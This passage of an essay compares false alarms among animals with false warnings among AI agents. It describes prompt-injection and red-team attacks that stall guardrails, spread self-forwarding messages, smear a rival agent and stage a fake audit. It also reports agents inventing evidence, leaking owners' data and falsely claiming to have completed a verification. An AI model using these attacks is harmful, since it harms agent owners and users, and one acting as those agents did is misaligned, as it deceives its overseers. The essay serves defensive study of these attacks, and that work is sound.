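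An experiment by Vila-Pouca and colleagues suggests that some guppies are harder to mislead than others. For three generations, they bred from fish that had survived a predator that ate about four in five of them. They then tested 50 females. Roughly half were descended from these survivors, and the rest from fish that had seen and smelled the predator but never faced it. Each female watched a video of a fish taking food from under a coloured disc, then chose between discs of two colours. About half the females saw a fish that had chosen the wrong colour.

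Among the ordinary guppies that learned the task, those with a misleading demonstrator needed 1.8 times as many trials as those with a correct one. Among the survivors' descendants, the type of demonstrator made no significant difference. The researchers had expected the opposite, because copying should be most useful where exploring alone is dangerous. One of their explanations is that places with many predators also have many false alarms, so fish there benefit from recovering quickly when others mislead them. That would fit a suggestion in the review *Social learning about predators* that animals learn fears from one another more readily in species whose alarms reliably mean serious danger.

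However, the guppy experiment was small, and the fish were looking for food in a safe tank. Vila-Pouca and colleagues cite other studies in which minnows and guppies relied more on others when there were signs of a predator. An animal that learns carefully when it is safe may therefore still copy others when it is frightened, as Lindström and Olsson's participants did.

### Bans in agents' memories

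AI agents can preserve a warning by saving it in a shared memory or writing it into an instruction file that every new agent reads before it starts work. They can also add the package to a blocklist, a list of things that their software refuses to install or open. A blocklist prevents even accidental tests of the warning, because it applies whatever an agent decides.

Agents can also warn newcomers directly. Wijk and colleagues report that some did so during the Hugging Face attack because they were mistaken about the grader.

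Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, tested how agents treat an inherited ban that is no longer justified. Each agent received six one-line memories about a business. One was a ban on reusing a targeted discount that had led to a loss of customers. A later record had withdrawn the ban, but the memory still contained it. The agent could look up the records behind two of the six memories, and looking up the ban would have revealed the correction. It then had to respond to a competitor's price cut, which made the discount tempting.

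Agents followed the outdated ban 77% of the time in the main run and 75% of the time in two further runs. They usually used their two lookups on other memories, but when they looked up the ban, they almost always followed the current record. When Nakayashiki reserved one of the two lookups for the ban, the share of decisions that agreed with the current record rose from 23% to 97%.

The wording of the ban seems to have discouraged agents from checking it. When the memory mentioned the discount without the bad result or the prohibition, agents looked up its source 67% of the time, compared with 20% when the ban was there. How often they checked the ban also depended on how many records they could look up:

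| Lookups allowed, out of six | Agents checked the ban | Expected if they chose at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 17% |
| 2 | 17% | 33% |
| 3 | 42% | 50% |
| 4 | 89% | 67% |

Agents therefore neglected the ban when they could check only a few memories, as is usual for an agent with a large store. Showing them the date of the latest record behind each memory did not help. In a store with three bans, one of them outdated, telling agents to prioritize memories that state a limit on one of their options raised the number of decisions that agreed with the current record from 16 out of 150 to all 150. This instruction worked partly because the outdated ban was on the option that tempted the agents. It might be less useful in a store with hundreds of bans.

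This is the closest test of an outdated warning in an agent's memory, but it involved single agents in scripted business decisions, so it does not show how often real bans go out of date or how a group would handle one. Results also varied by model. Claude Haiku 4.5 looked up the ban every time in one run, while ten other models followed the outdated ban 63% of the time overall. Still, the agents had an easier task than the animals did, because they could check the ban by reading a record and did not have to risk injury to learn that a fear was false.

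Agents can be equally reluctant to recheck what they have learned themselves. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) let agents complete a task with a tool such as a calendar, then changed how the tool worked without telling them. When the documentation fully explained the new version, agents new to the task succeeded at least 88% of the time, but agents with outdated experience succeeded at most 49% of the time. Experienced agents searched the documentation before acting in no more than 6% of runs. The study covered habits, not warnings, but an outdated warning should be even harder to notice, because an agent that avoids a package doesn't get a result that could reveal the mistake, as it would after using a tool wrongly.

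A mistaken ban may return after someone deletes it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how this can happen. Agents follow the ban, their work records reflect it, and an agent that later draws lessons from those records may arrive at the same rule. For example, if agents avoid a package for a month, that month's records will include many successful projects that did without it. An agent could conclude that avoiding the package is good practice, even if someone has already deleted the ban. Wang and colleagues found associations between earlier and later rules that fit this explanation, but these don't prove that one rule caused the other.

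A ban can also broaden as agents revise their notes. According to *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), models that keep rewriting their lessons tend to overgeneralise them, and small errors accumulate because each revision starts from the last. In one test, a model was 43% accurate when it rewrote its existing notes, compared with 64% when it could add and delete notes but not edit them. In the same way, a note about one version of a package could turn into a ban on everything from its publisher.

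An agent may miss an all-clear even when it is stored in the same memory as the warning. *STALE* (2026), a test of whether agents recognise outdated memories, includes a user who had moved from Seattle to Austin. When a question was worded as if the user still lived in Seattle, the memory system ranked an old note about Seattle first and the best note about Austin tenth, and the model gave advice for Seattle. An agent that searches its memory for the dangers of a package may likewise find the old warning at the top and the all-clear much further down.

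## How can an attacker use false alarms?

Most of the false alarms described so far were mistakes, but some animals regularly give alarm calls when no predator is near and benefit when others flee. Biologists have worked out how these animals keep fooling others, and much of what they found also applies to people who send false warnings to AI agents.

### Drongos and capuchins

Fork-tailed drongos are African birds that spend over a quarter of their time following other animals, such as meerkats and pied babblers. When a drongo sees a predator, it gives an alarm call, and the others run for cover. Having a lookout lets them spend more time feeding. But when one of them finds something large to eat, the drongo may call with no predator around and take the food its victim abandons.

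*Flexible alarm mimicry in drongos* (Flower, 2014) reports 688 attempted thefts by 64 wild drongos, observed for 847.5 hours in the Kalahari Desert. Theft supplies 23% of the drongos' food by weight. Drongos use at least 51 different calls in their false alarms, 45 of which imitate other species. Each bird knows between 9 and 32 of them.

To find out why this variety helps, Flower played recorded alarms to babblers that had just received food. They took longer to start eating again after an imitated alarm than after a drongo's own. In a second experiment, 22 babblers heard three alarms, 20 minutes apart. The babblers reacted less to the third alarm when all three were the same, but not when the third was a different call.

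Wild drongos use false alarm calls to steal food from other animals. In 151 cases where a drongo tried the same target again, it changed its call about 74% of the time. Drongos were more likely to change the call if the last attempt had failed, and after a failure they stole food more often with a new call than with the old one.

The babblers had become used to one sound, so a new one fooled them again. An attacker can reword a false warning far more easily than a drongo can learn a new call. Flower suggests that victims could defend themselves by judging a caller by all its calls, as vervet monkeys did in Cheney and Seyfarth's experiment. That would give deceivers a reason to disguise who they are, as an attacker might by opening a new account for each warning.

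Tufted capuchin monkeys deceive members of their own group. In *Monkeys crying wolf?*, Wheeler (2009) hung platforms with pieces of banana in the trees of an Argentine forest and watched a group of 23 to 28 monkeys in 321 experiments. Low-ranking monkeys have more to gain from scaring their rivals away, because only high-ranking monkeys can push others off a platform.

Wheeler counted a burst of alarm calls as deceptive only if there was no predator or anything resembling one, no monkey was attacking the caller, and no other monkey had called in the previous minute. He recorded 25 such bursts, 24 of them from low-ranking monkeys. In 20 cases the caller was within 2 metres of a platform with food, although callers spent only about 43% of their time that close. Ten of the bursts made at least one other monkey flee, and in seven of those the caller probably got more food as a result.

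### Do the animals mean to deceive?

Biologists can use the term "functional deception" to study false alarms without settling whether the sender intends to deceive. *Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?* gives three criteria for it: the signal belongs to the sender's normal repertoire, the sender gives it out of context when the receiver is likely to misread it, and the receiver's usual response benefits the sender.

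Deliberate deception would require a capuchin to understand that others will believe there is a predator. Wheeler offers two simpler explanations. A monkey that once called near food and then got a banana may have learned that calling brings bananas. Or low-ranking monkeys may call because they are stressed when others keep them from food. Evidence for this is that captive capuchins with high levels of a stress hormone give more of these calls. Kean, Tiddi and colleagues (2017) note in *Feeling anxious?* that there is little evidence that such deception takes complex thought.

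Flower is similarly cautious about drongos. Different mechanisms can produce similar behaviour, so this kind of flexible deceit may not show that an animal understands what others think, though some researchers treat it as a sign of that. An AI agent could also start giving false alarms without planning to deceive anyone. If its warnings happen to make other agents leave a busy machine, and training rewards it for finishing quickly, it might learn to warn more often.

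It is also unclear what the victims take an alarm call to mean. Wheeler and Hammerschmidt (2013), in *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*, report that capuchins often ignore alarm calls when there is food to compete for. The monkeys may interpret the calls differently in that situation. Or, as the University of Kent's *Proximate mechanisms underlying tactical deception and counter-deception in capuchin monkeys* suggests, they may still take a call to mean a predator but accept the risk to keep their food.

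### Why false alarms keep working

A capuchin that reacts to a false alarm loses a little food, but one that ignores a true alarm may die. Wheeler cites bird studies in which listeners regularly reacted to alarms even though most were false. A deceiver can therefore benefit for a long time if enough of the warnings are honest and the danger is serious.

The package example shows how much room this leaves an attacker. For every 10,000 packages, the sender gives 90 true warnings and 495 false ones. An agent that heeds a true warning loses 1 unit instead of 50, so it gains 49. It loses 1 unit on each false warning. Overall, the warnings save it

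*49 × 90 − 495 = 3,915 units*

Each fake warning it obeys uses up one of those units. An attacker whose fakes look just like the sender's own warnings could therefore add about 3,900 of them before the agent would do better to ignore them all. By then only 2% of the warnings would be true, which is the agent's threshold for acting. The attacker has less room if the sender catches fewer malicious packages or the danger is milder:

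| True warnings | Loss from a malicious package | Fakes an attacker could add |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 50 | 3,915 |
| 45 | 50 | 1,710 |
| 90 | 10 | 315 |

With twenty agents, 3,900 fake warnings would waste 78,000 units of work. In practice, agents might start ignoring warnings much sooner, but then they would also install the malicious packages that the true warnings were about.

Testing each flagged package before halting makes false alarms less harmful, because the second test described earlier takes only 0.2 units. That test would be worth running even if an attacker flagged every safe package, provided the agents could keep up with nearly 10,000 tests. An attacker might therefore try to flag more packages than the agents can test.

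An attacker can use false alarms to stop agents from working, discredit a rival agent or product, persuade agents to adopt a harmful "remedy", or wear down their trust in warnings before a real attack.

### Stopping work

An attacker could delay a competitor's product by falsely reporting a flaw in software that all the competitor's agents use. Many AI systems also have a guardrail, a filter that blocks requests or actions classified as dangerous, and attackers can make it block harmless ones.

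Two papers from 2025 describe early versions of false-alarm attacks. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* covers an attack that adds short, innocent-looking text to the templates people use to write requests. The guardrail then misclassifies most safe requests as unsafe and rejects them. In *Hoist with His Own Petard*, the attacker plants text in the documents a model searches before it answers. The text looks like an attempt to make the model break its rules, so the model refuses to answer an ordinary question.

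A newer attack stalls the guardrail without having to convince it that anything is dangerous. Some guardrails are language models that reason about each action before allowing it. *From Shield to Target* (2026) planted text that imitated the format of a guardrail's own analysis, which drew the guardrails into reasoning that used 13 to 63 times as much text as normal. In complete systems, the delay grew up to 148-fold, which would stretch a two-second check to about five minutes.

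The attacker needed no access to the agent or its instructions. Text developed against one openly available model also worked on eight other guardrail models. When several agents shared a guardrail, a single document could stall all of them. Some guardrails let actions through unchecked when they run out of resources, so an attack that at first only stops work can eventually remove the protection.

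An attacker can also spread a message that stops agents from working. *CORBA* (2025) describes a message that keeps an agent busy producing junk and makes it pass the message to its neighbours, until every reachable agent is stuck. The survey *From Thinker to Society* (2026) explains that such messages often contain only harmless-looking instructions, so training models to refuse harmful requests offers limited protection. A warning would be a good disguise for such a message, since true warnings also include instructions to stop work and tell others.

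Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes a message spreading in this way during attacks that its staff carried out on a live internal platform. The platform had over 100 agents, each acting for a person. They posted on a forum, sent private messages, traded goods and voted on one another's posts. A timer activated them every few minutes, and by the time of the test they had weeks of shared history.

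In one attack, the researchers sent an agent a message, presented as a relay game, with instructions to send back its owner's private wallet data and forward the message to another agent. All six agents in the test group complied. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for over twelve minutes, until the agents reached limits on how much they could do. This used more than 100 model calls, which the agents' owners had to pay for.

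### Turning agents against a rival

A company could falsely claim that a competitor's product leaks data, or an agent competing for work could accuse another of faking results. Microsoft's researchers tested such a smear by manipulating one agent, "Bob", into posting a made-up claim that another, "Charlie", was behaving suspiciously. They then nudged a few other agents to upvote the post and add comments that seemed to support it.

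The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents. Bob wrote 108 of them, although the idea had not been his. Other agents invented evidence, including a claim that Charlie had been "probing for access permissions". A comment calling the discussion "a vibes-based witch hunt" received more downvotes than upvotes.

An agent that counted the comments might think 42 agents had each noticed something, when nobody had observed anything. This is worse than counting one observation several times, because the invented details made the later comments look like new evidence.

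The attacker never posted anything, and nothing in the activity led back to it. Bob's owner had neither written nor approved the accusation, but Bob's reputation was at stake. The honesty condition fails here because a penalty for lying does not deter an attacker if it falls on somebody else. The platform did restrict agents with low scores, but that rule could also have punished Charlie or the agent that objected.

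Microsoft Research describes only one smear campaign, and the researchers' nudges helped it, so it does not show how often a smear would succeed. The agents ran on models ranging from GPT-4o to the GPT-5 class. In Anthropic's experiment with lying scouts, newer models were generally better at identifying the liar, and agents running on newer models might also be harder to recruit into a smear.

### Offering a harmful remedy

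A false warning can do more damage if it also includes steps for protecting against the supposed threat. An agent that believes its project is in danger may follow the attacker's instructions to install a replacement, change its settings or hand over information to an investigator.

Microsoft's researchers tried this with a fake audit. They registered three agents under official-sounding names, which required only the usual sign-up. Each agent contacted the same victim about the audit, in different words and at slightly different times. Each also named the other two as independent auditors who could confirm the story, so a victim that tried to check it was asking the attacker.

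Many agents complied. One received all three messages within eight seconds, then named five agents it had exchanged private messages with and summarised each conversation. Another added text from the attacker to its own standing instructions, which could influence everything it did afterwards. A third claimed to have already completed the verification, but the system's logs contained no record of it.

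Some agents refused, and one wrote, "A chorus is not a credential." Agreement among three independent auditors would have been strong evidence, but three accounts belonging to one attacker add nothing. Yang and colleagues point out a related weakness. Saying that a system can withstand a certain share of malicious agents means little if newcomers can join freely, because an attacker can raise that share by registering more accounts.

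In some cases, agents also forwarded made-up security alerts to their human owners, whom the attacker had never contacted. The owners may have had less reason to doubt these alerts because they came from their own agents.

A few agents became more cautious without anyone telling them to. One had only a general instruction to protect its owner's private data, but began posting frequent warnings about suspicious content. Another wrote a privacy manifesto that became one of the forum's top posts. Other agents later repeated the manifesto's language when refusing attacks that had previously worked.

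This is one of the few observations of warnings from AI agents apparently making other agents safer. But Microsoft Research gives no figures for the change and did not compare the network with one that had no manifesto. Posts and votes had also spread the smear against Charlie, so the same channels can carry both good and bad warnings.

A remedy can also be harmful by accident. In November 2026, an AI scanner sent 45 warnings to curl, an open-source program for transferring data that runs on most phones and servers. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that one warning proposed a repair that would have replaced correct code with code that had the weakness it warned about. The maintainers noticed the error, but an agent instructed to apply security fixes immediately might not have.

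### Wearing out trust

An attacker who plans to use a real malicious package could first send false warnings until nobody pays attention to warnings. The curl project shows how a long flood of warnings affects its recipients, although they are people rather than AI agents, and the senders mostly seem to have wanted money or credit, not to prepare an attack.

The curl project used to pay for reports of security flaws. During 2025, people increasingly used AI to write reports about flaws that did not exist. LWN, a news site about open-source software, describes how curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, responded. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked a little better, but not well enough. A penalty attached to an account deters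 few people if accounts are free, as with the agents that return under a new name.

The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026 and reopened its usual reporting channel in March. By April, Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos*, the invented flaws had almost disappeared, but reports were arriving at about twice the rate of 2025, which was already more than double that of earlier years. Almost all involved AI. Between 15% and 16% described real vulnerabilities, about the same share as before AI, and many others described ordinary bugs. In an informal poll, people from more than two dozen other projects, including Linux and Firefox, told Stenberg they saw the same trend.

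That share is close to the 15.4% of warnings that are true in the package example, where an agent should heed every warning. The curl maintainers also had good reason to read the reports, but they had too few people to do it and became overloaded. A lack of trust had little to do with the problem.

In *curl summer of bliss* (2026), Stenberg announced that the curl project would accept no vulnerability reports in July. Anyone who found a flaw that month had to wait until 3 August to report it. An attacker that could deliberately cause such a pause would have a month to exploit a flaw while the project turned away reports about it.

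The flood of reports resumed, and Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* of 24 October 2026 mentions about ten new ones a day. From 26 October, the project required people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public and kept only the more serious ones private. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) explains that this does not reduce the work but may spread it among more people. Public reporting also gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users receive the repair, so the project limited the change to less serious flaws.

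When some people advised Stenberg to disregard anything written with AI, he replied in *ignore the slop* (2026) that ignoring real vulnerabilities because AI had found them would leave users exposed. His newsletter of 14 November supports this, reporting that Anthropic had found a high-severity flaw in curl and that 18 confirmed vulnerabilities were awaiting publication with the next release.

Because of that discovery, Stenberg thought it could be useful to join Anthropic's scanning service, and another maintainer, Max Dymond, enrolled the project. The service sent the 45 warnings in November. The maintainers had reached a verdict on all of them within two weeks:

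| Verdict | Warnings |
|---|---|
| Real vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Stenberg considers the reports good but "way too eager" to call a bug a vulnerability. Curl had also recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, which lowers the share of reports it confirms. Most of the warnings concerned situations that no user had run into, and the reports were very long, so even the accurate ones took a lot of time. An attacker could therefore use up a project's time with reports that are true but trivial, which would be harder to dismiss than false ones. Stenberg wrote that curl may reconsider taking part if the findings remain this minor.

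## Which designs keep warnings useful?

Many of the AI scanner's warnings to curl described real defects but overstated their severity. Grading severity more accurately would have helped there, but it would not prevent deliberately false warnings or correct outdated ones. Researchers have tested some remedies for these problems on AI agents. Other remedies are still proposals, and simple calculations show where they would help.

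### Graded alerts

If every alert looks the same, receivers have to treat a faint suspicion like a confirmed attack. Graded alerts let them match their response to the danger. In the package example, postponing an installation is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 2%, but removing the package from every project is worthwhile only if it is above 50%. An ordinary warning is right 15.4% of the time, so it should make agents postpone the installation but not remove the package.

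*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposes a similar scale for AI companies that discover a danger in a model already in use. The company could block certain users, limit how often people can use the model, switch off some features, prohibit some uses or shut the model down. It would decide in advance what should trigger each step. In one scenario, a company responds to misuse by limiting requests per hour. It exempts customers such as emergency services, and lifts the limit several months later.

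That scheme is untested, but Canale's policy of sending the most serious security alerts straight to analysts worked well and supports part of the idea.

Grading warnings fails if senders can choose their own grades. An attacker will choose the highest, and an honest sender may exaggerate to get attention. Calculating the grade from evidence, such as the number of independent checks that found the danger, is safer. Software should also copy the grade in a field separate from the message text, because relays that rewrite a message often drop its hedges.

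### Provenance

A warning's provenance records who first observed the danger, how and when they observed it, and who passed the warning on. Receivers can use it to tell, for example, that three messages repeat one observation or that a warning is a month old.

*When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue et al., 2026) tested how well groups combine what their members have seen. Five agents each saw only part of a story in which people moved an object from place to place, but together they had enough information to work out where it ended up. A majority found the right place in 72.5% of runs when all five were honest, but in 14.2% when one important witness lied. Honest agents kept spreading the lie even after the liar had left.

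The liars invented an extra move, claimed to have watched for longer than they had, or presented an old report as new. If senders write their own provenance records, they can put the same lies in them. Software could instead record when an agent read a file or received a message, which would expose a false date. An invented observation is harder to expose because someone has to look again.

Yan and colleagues also added observers that had seen none of the events. These observers made groups less likely to agree on the wrong place, but no more likely to find the right one. Similarly, a reviewer that only rereads a warning may cast doubt on it without finding out whether the package is safe.

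A simpler measure is to label text that another agent wrote, as Claude Code already does. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes such labels as a defence against malicious messages that spread between agents, but they do not identify who first observed the risk.

Receivers also have to use the record correctly, which some models failed to do in the experiments on double counting. Software that groups reports by source before an agent reads them would help, but it would still need information on how much reports from one source share their errors.

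### Sender identity and track records

An attacker with three accounts can pose as three independent witnesses, and an agent that can change its name can escape a bad reputation. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose giving each running agent a unique ID. The ID could carry certificates about, for example, which tools the agent can use, and link the agent to any sub-agents it creates. Identity binding, a separate step, would tie the agent to a person or company that is accountable for it.

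With fixed IDs, receivers could keep a record of each sender's hits and false alarms.

A deposit that senders lose if they are caught lying could deter even a sender that will never return. Chan and colleagues list escrow, in which a third party holds money until both sides have kept an agreement, as a way to make agents' promises credible. In the earlier example of the shared test machine, where lying gained 4 hours and the chance of discovery was 0.2, the deposit would have to be worth more than 4/0.2 = 20 hours. Senders would need assurance that they would not lose their deposits for honest mistakes.

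An ID shows who sent a warning, but not whether the warning is true. Attackers can steal an ID or trick its owner. Microsoft's researchers, for example, tricked one agent into smearing another. Certificates can mislead too. Chan and colleagues describe TrustARC, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. One study found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without it.

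### Checking before relaying

A relay that checks a claim can stop a false alarm before other agents build on it. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a software layer that checks the claims in every message between agents. It can be added to an existing system without changing which agents talk to each other.

The software splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It marks a claim green and lets it through if the claim follows from the record. If a claim contradicts the record, the software marks it red and returns the message to its sender with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite the message. It marks all other claims yellow.

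The fastest setting forwards yellow claims tagged as uncertain. The balanced setting verifies only those from agents whose messages influence many others, and the strict setting verifies them all. To verify a claim, the software looks for outside evidence and uses a language model to judge it. If the sender keeps resubmitting a red claim, the software eventually removes it and lets the rest of the message through.

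Xie and colleagues attacked six popular frameworks for building multi-agent systems by inserting one false claim into the agents' messages. A plain false claim rarely reached the final result. When the researchers disguised it as an urgent security fix, it did so in 77% to 100% of runs in five of the frameworks. They then tested the defence on three frameworks, with plain claims, fake security fixes and fake company rules:

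| Defence | False claim kept out of the result | Result also usable | Seconds per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 92 |
| New layer, fastest setting | 89% | 88% | 150 |
| New layer, balanced setting | 93% | 91% | 180 |
| New layer, strict setting | 94% | 93% | 218 |
| Filter that judges whole messages | 79% | 11% | 99 |
| Guard that restricts which agent acts next | 76% | 16% | 65 |

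The last two defences kept out most false claims but usually left the agents without a usable result. The new layer avoided this by removing individual claims. In a separate test, the strict setting added roughly three minutes to runs that took about 41 seconds with no defence. It also used nearly three times as much text as the fastest setting, for a gain of only five percentage points.

When the layer could identify false claims but not block them, it kept them out of only 3% of results, about the same as with no defence. The layer also worked less well in one framework, LangGraph, where nearly a quarter of the fake security fixes got through on every setting.

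The experiment measured how well the layer stops false alarms but didn't test how it treats true warnings. A warning about a new danger may have no outside evidence yet, so the strict setting would delay it and might never confirm it. If the record contains the claim that a package is safe, the layer could mark a true warning about that package as red and send it back. A safer version would let such a warning through with a tag while someone checks it.

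### Requiring confirmation

Receivers can also wait until several checkers have found the same danger. Suppose five independent checkers each catch 90% of malicious packages and flag 5% of safe ones. The chance that at least two flag a safe package is

*1 − 0.95^5 − 5 × 0.05 × 0.95^4 ≈ 2.3%*

and the chance that at least two flag a malicious one is

*1 − 0.1^5 − 5 × 0.9 × 0.1^4 ≈ 99.95%*

Requiring two flags therefore reduces both false alarms and misses compared with a single checker. The table shows the effect of other requirements, using the losses from the package example:

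| Rule | Safe packages flagged | Malicious packages caught | Loss per agent, per 10,000 packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 5% | 90% | 1,085 |
| At least 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 99.999% | 2,340 |
| At least 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 99.95% | 326 |
| At least 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 99.1% | 153 |
| At least 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 91.9% | 499 |
| All 5 | Under 0.001% | 59.0% | 2,107 |

Requiring three flags works best here. If exactly two of the five checkers flag a package, the chance that it is malicious is only 0.4%, because the other three passed it. With three flags the chance is 39%, enough to justify postponing an installation, and with four it is 99%, enough to justify removing the package everywhere. The alert level could therefore depend on the number of flags, provided that checkers report passes as well as flags.

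These losses leave out the work of checking every package five times. A rule that takes less work is to consult the other four checkers only when the first flags a package, and to halt if at least one of them agrees. This reduces false alarms to 0.9% and the loss to 682 units, with extra checks on only 585 packages. It doesn't catch more malicious packages, because the other checkers don't recheck the ones that the first missed.

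If the five checkers are copies that always make the same mistakes, either all of them flag a package or none does, so false alarms stay at 5% and detection at 90% however many flags the rule requires. If they behave like copies for half of all packages and independently for the rest, requiring two flags gives 3.6% false alarms and 95% detection. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, recommends running monitors on different models from the agents they watch, ideally models from different families.

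Checkers should also report before they see one another's verdicts. According to *Silent Dissent* (2026), agents that give in to a majority can retain an internal trace of their original view. Agreement after a discussion may therefore overstate how many agents reached the same conclusion on their own.

### What waiting for confirmation costs

A confirmation rule that requires a second flag can slow true alarms as well as false ones, as damping can in a school of fish. An attack may proceed before the second flag arrives.

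*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) examined a related problem in single language models, which sometimes get stuck repeating themselves until they run out of space. The researchers trained small programs, called probes, to read a model's internal activity and raise an alarm before the repetition began. They set each probe's sensitivity so that about 5% of normal responses would trigger a false alarm.

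They then required 16 or 64 flags in a row to raise an alarm, with one flag per token (a word or piece of a word). This let them make the probes more sensitive without causing more false alarms, since isolated flags no longer counted. The first alarm came no earlier, because it couldn't be raised until the run of flags was complete. When a single flag was enough, the typical first alarm from one probe on the model Mistral came 76 tokens after the repetition began. It came after 78 tokens when 16 flags were required and after 103 when 64 were required.

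Five separate checkers might do better than one probe flagging repeatedly, because the probe's successive flags are not independent. If the checkers work at the same time, the delay lasts only until enough of them have answered. Designers should measure when an alarm comes as well as whether it is right. In the same study, a rule that flagged any response that reached the length limit scored almost perfectly on a common measure of accuracy, although it never gave an alarm until the response was over.

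### Expiry dates and all-clears

A false warning can keep agents away from a safe package for months. An expiry date prompts someone to review the warning. Letting the warning lapse without a review would be risky, because the passage of time is not evidence that a package is safe. If nobody has learned anything new, the chance that the package is malicious is still 15.4%. If it passes one independent check of the same accuracy, that chance falls to 1.9%, just below the 2% threshold.

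Nakayashiki's experiment supports scheduled checks, because reserving one lookup for an outdated ban was enough to make most agents follow the current record. Each check takes time from the agent's other work, so low-grade warnings might share one check when they expire.

An all-clear is more useful if it arrives early. Xie and colleagues found that an average of 1.0 rounds of messages already contained an error when a correction arrived at the second step, compared with 3.9 when it arrived at the sixth. They did not measure how often late corrections failed, but a later correction left agents with more mistaken work to undo.

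Each warning should have its own number, and an all-clear should cite that number. Software could then mark every stored copy of the warning as withdrawn and notify the agents that relayed it. This would make a search less likely to find the old warning without its withdrawal.

Attackers can also exploit all-clears. In the package example, an agent loses 1 unit by believing a false warning but 50 by believing a false all-clear for a malicious package. Receivers should therefore require better evidence for an all-clear than for a warning, and that evidence should not come only from the package's publisher.

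### A first response that agents can undo

Agents can act on a doubtful warning at once if the action is easy to reverse. If the warning is about a software package, an agent that has not installed it can wait, and one already running it can cut off the package's internet access. This limits the loss from a false alarm and gives the agents time to check whether the warning is true.

Chan and colleagues propose rollbacks, which return a system to an earlier saved state. They also suggest that the operator of a message service could take back messages that carry malicious instructions. Websites could give agents and people separate channels, then close the agents' channel during an attack while people continue to use the site.

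A rollback requires saved copies and rules about who may order it, and it cannot make a stolen password secret again. Even small pauses add up if an attacker triggers them repeatedly. A pause should therefore have a time limit and lead to a check, and it should not depend on any replacement that the warning recommends.

### Protecting a lone dissenter

Sometimes only one agent has seen a danger, so nobody can confirm its warning yet. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) examined how often a lone dissenter is right. Three models from different companies answered 1,754 questions, first separately and then over two rounds of discussion. They ended up split two to one on 686 of them, and the dissenter was right on 25.5% of these.

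A majority vote would pick the wrong answer in all of those cases. Voting also doesn't account for how much harm each mistake would do. If a lone warning about a package were right 25.5% of the time, the majority would usually be right, but agents should still halt because the threshold for halting is 2%.

He et al. trained a small program to decide when to overrule the majority. Its inputs included whether the dissenter kept its position and whether it offered new evidence. The program was right 81.2% of the time when it overruled the majority, and it improved results on all six question sets. Using a language model to make the same decision made results worse. The program's advantage may be smaller on new questions, because the researchers adjusted its cutoff separately for each set.

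A dissenter also has to speak up. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, use a mathematical model to work out when discussion can correct a wrong majority. It can do so only if agents hide their disagreement less often than

*c\* = γ / (γ + a)*

Here *a* is how often an agent that goes along with the majority also adopts the majority's view privately, and *γ* is how strongly agents that see disagreement move towards the right answer. If *a* is 0.5 and *γ* is 0.6, the group can recover only if agents hide less than 55% of their disagreements. If *a* rises to 0.9, the limit falls to 40%.

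In experiments with nine language models, Mansuri and colleagues found that telling agents to answer honestly made them hide fewer disagreements, and groups gained more from discussion. Telling them to value cohesion had the opposite effect. Models that reason at length before answering hid their disagreements less often but readily adopted the majority's view. When the researchers forced agents to state every disagreement, only one of the four models tested did better. The other three had already been giving the same answers in public as in private.

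A debate design can protect dissent without making agents stubborn. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) tested a method that adjusts how agents influence each other during a debate. On one set of maths problems, correct minorities gave in to a wrong majority 12.5% of the time, compared with 43.3% in an ordinary debate. Mistaken minorities also became more likely to accept a correct majority.

A designer could combine these ideas by letting each agent send a few warnings a week that checkers must review, even if the agent's coordinator or peers disagree. The limit would stop one agent from flooding the checkers, as long as it could not get more warnings by opening new accounts. But an agent that had used up its quota might have to stay silent about a real danger.

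### Where the remedies conflict

Making agents more sceptical protects them from liars, but it also makes them ignore true messages. Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, gave five models 196 false notices, such as requests for payments or passwords, and a genuine counterpart for each. The models rated how credible a notice was and then received a request to act on it. A general warning that notices might be misleading had these effects:

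| Model | Acted on false notices | Acted on genuine notices |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 29% → 7% | 89% → 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% → 53% | 96% → 78% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% → 52% | 99% → 92% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 83% → 79% | 99% → 97% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% → 97% | 100% → 100% |

If an agent in the package example changed as Gemini did, the share of the 90 true warnings it heeded would fall by 41 percentage points. Each true warning heeded saves 49 units, so the agent would lose about 1,800 units. The share of the 495 false warnings it obeyed would also fall, by 22 points, but this would save only about 110 units. If obeying a false warning instead meant installing an attacker's replacement and losing 50 units, the same 22-point fall would save about 5,400 units. Agents can therefore be trusting when following a warning only means waiting, but should be much more suspicious when it means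 installing something.

Agents sometimes act on notices they distrust. Without the general warning, the models acted on between 27% and 99% of the false notices they had rated untrustworthy. Asking for a rating first reduced the share of false notices they acted on by 15 percentage points. A system that depends on an agent's judgement should still have software that blocks the most dangerous actions.

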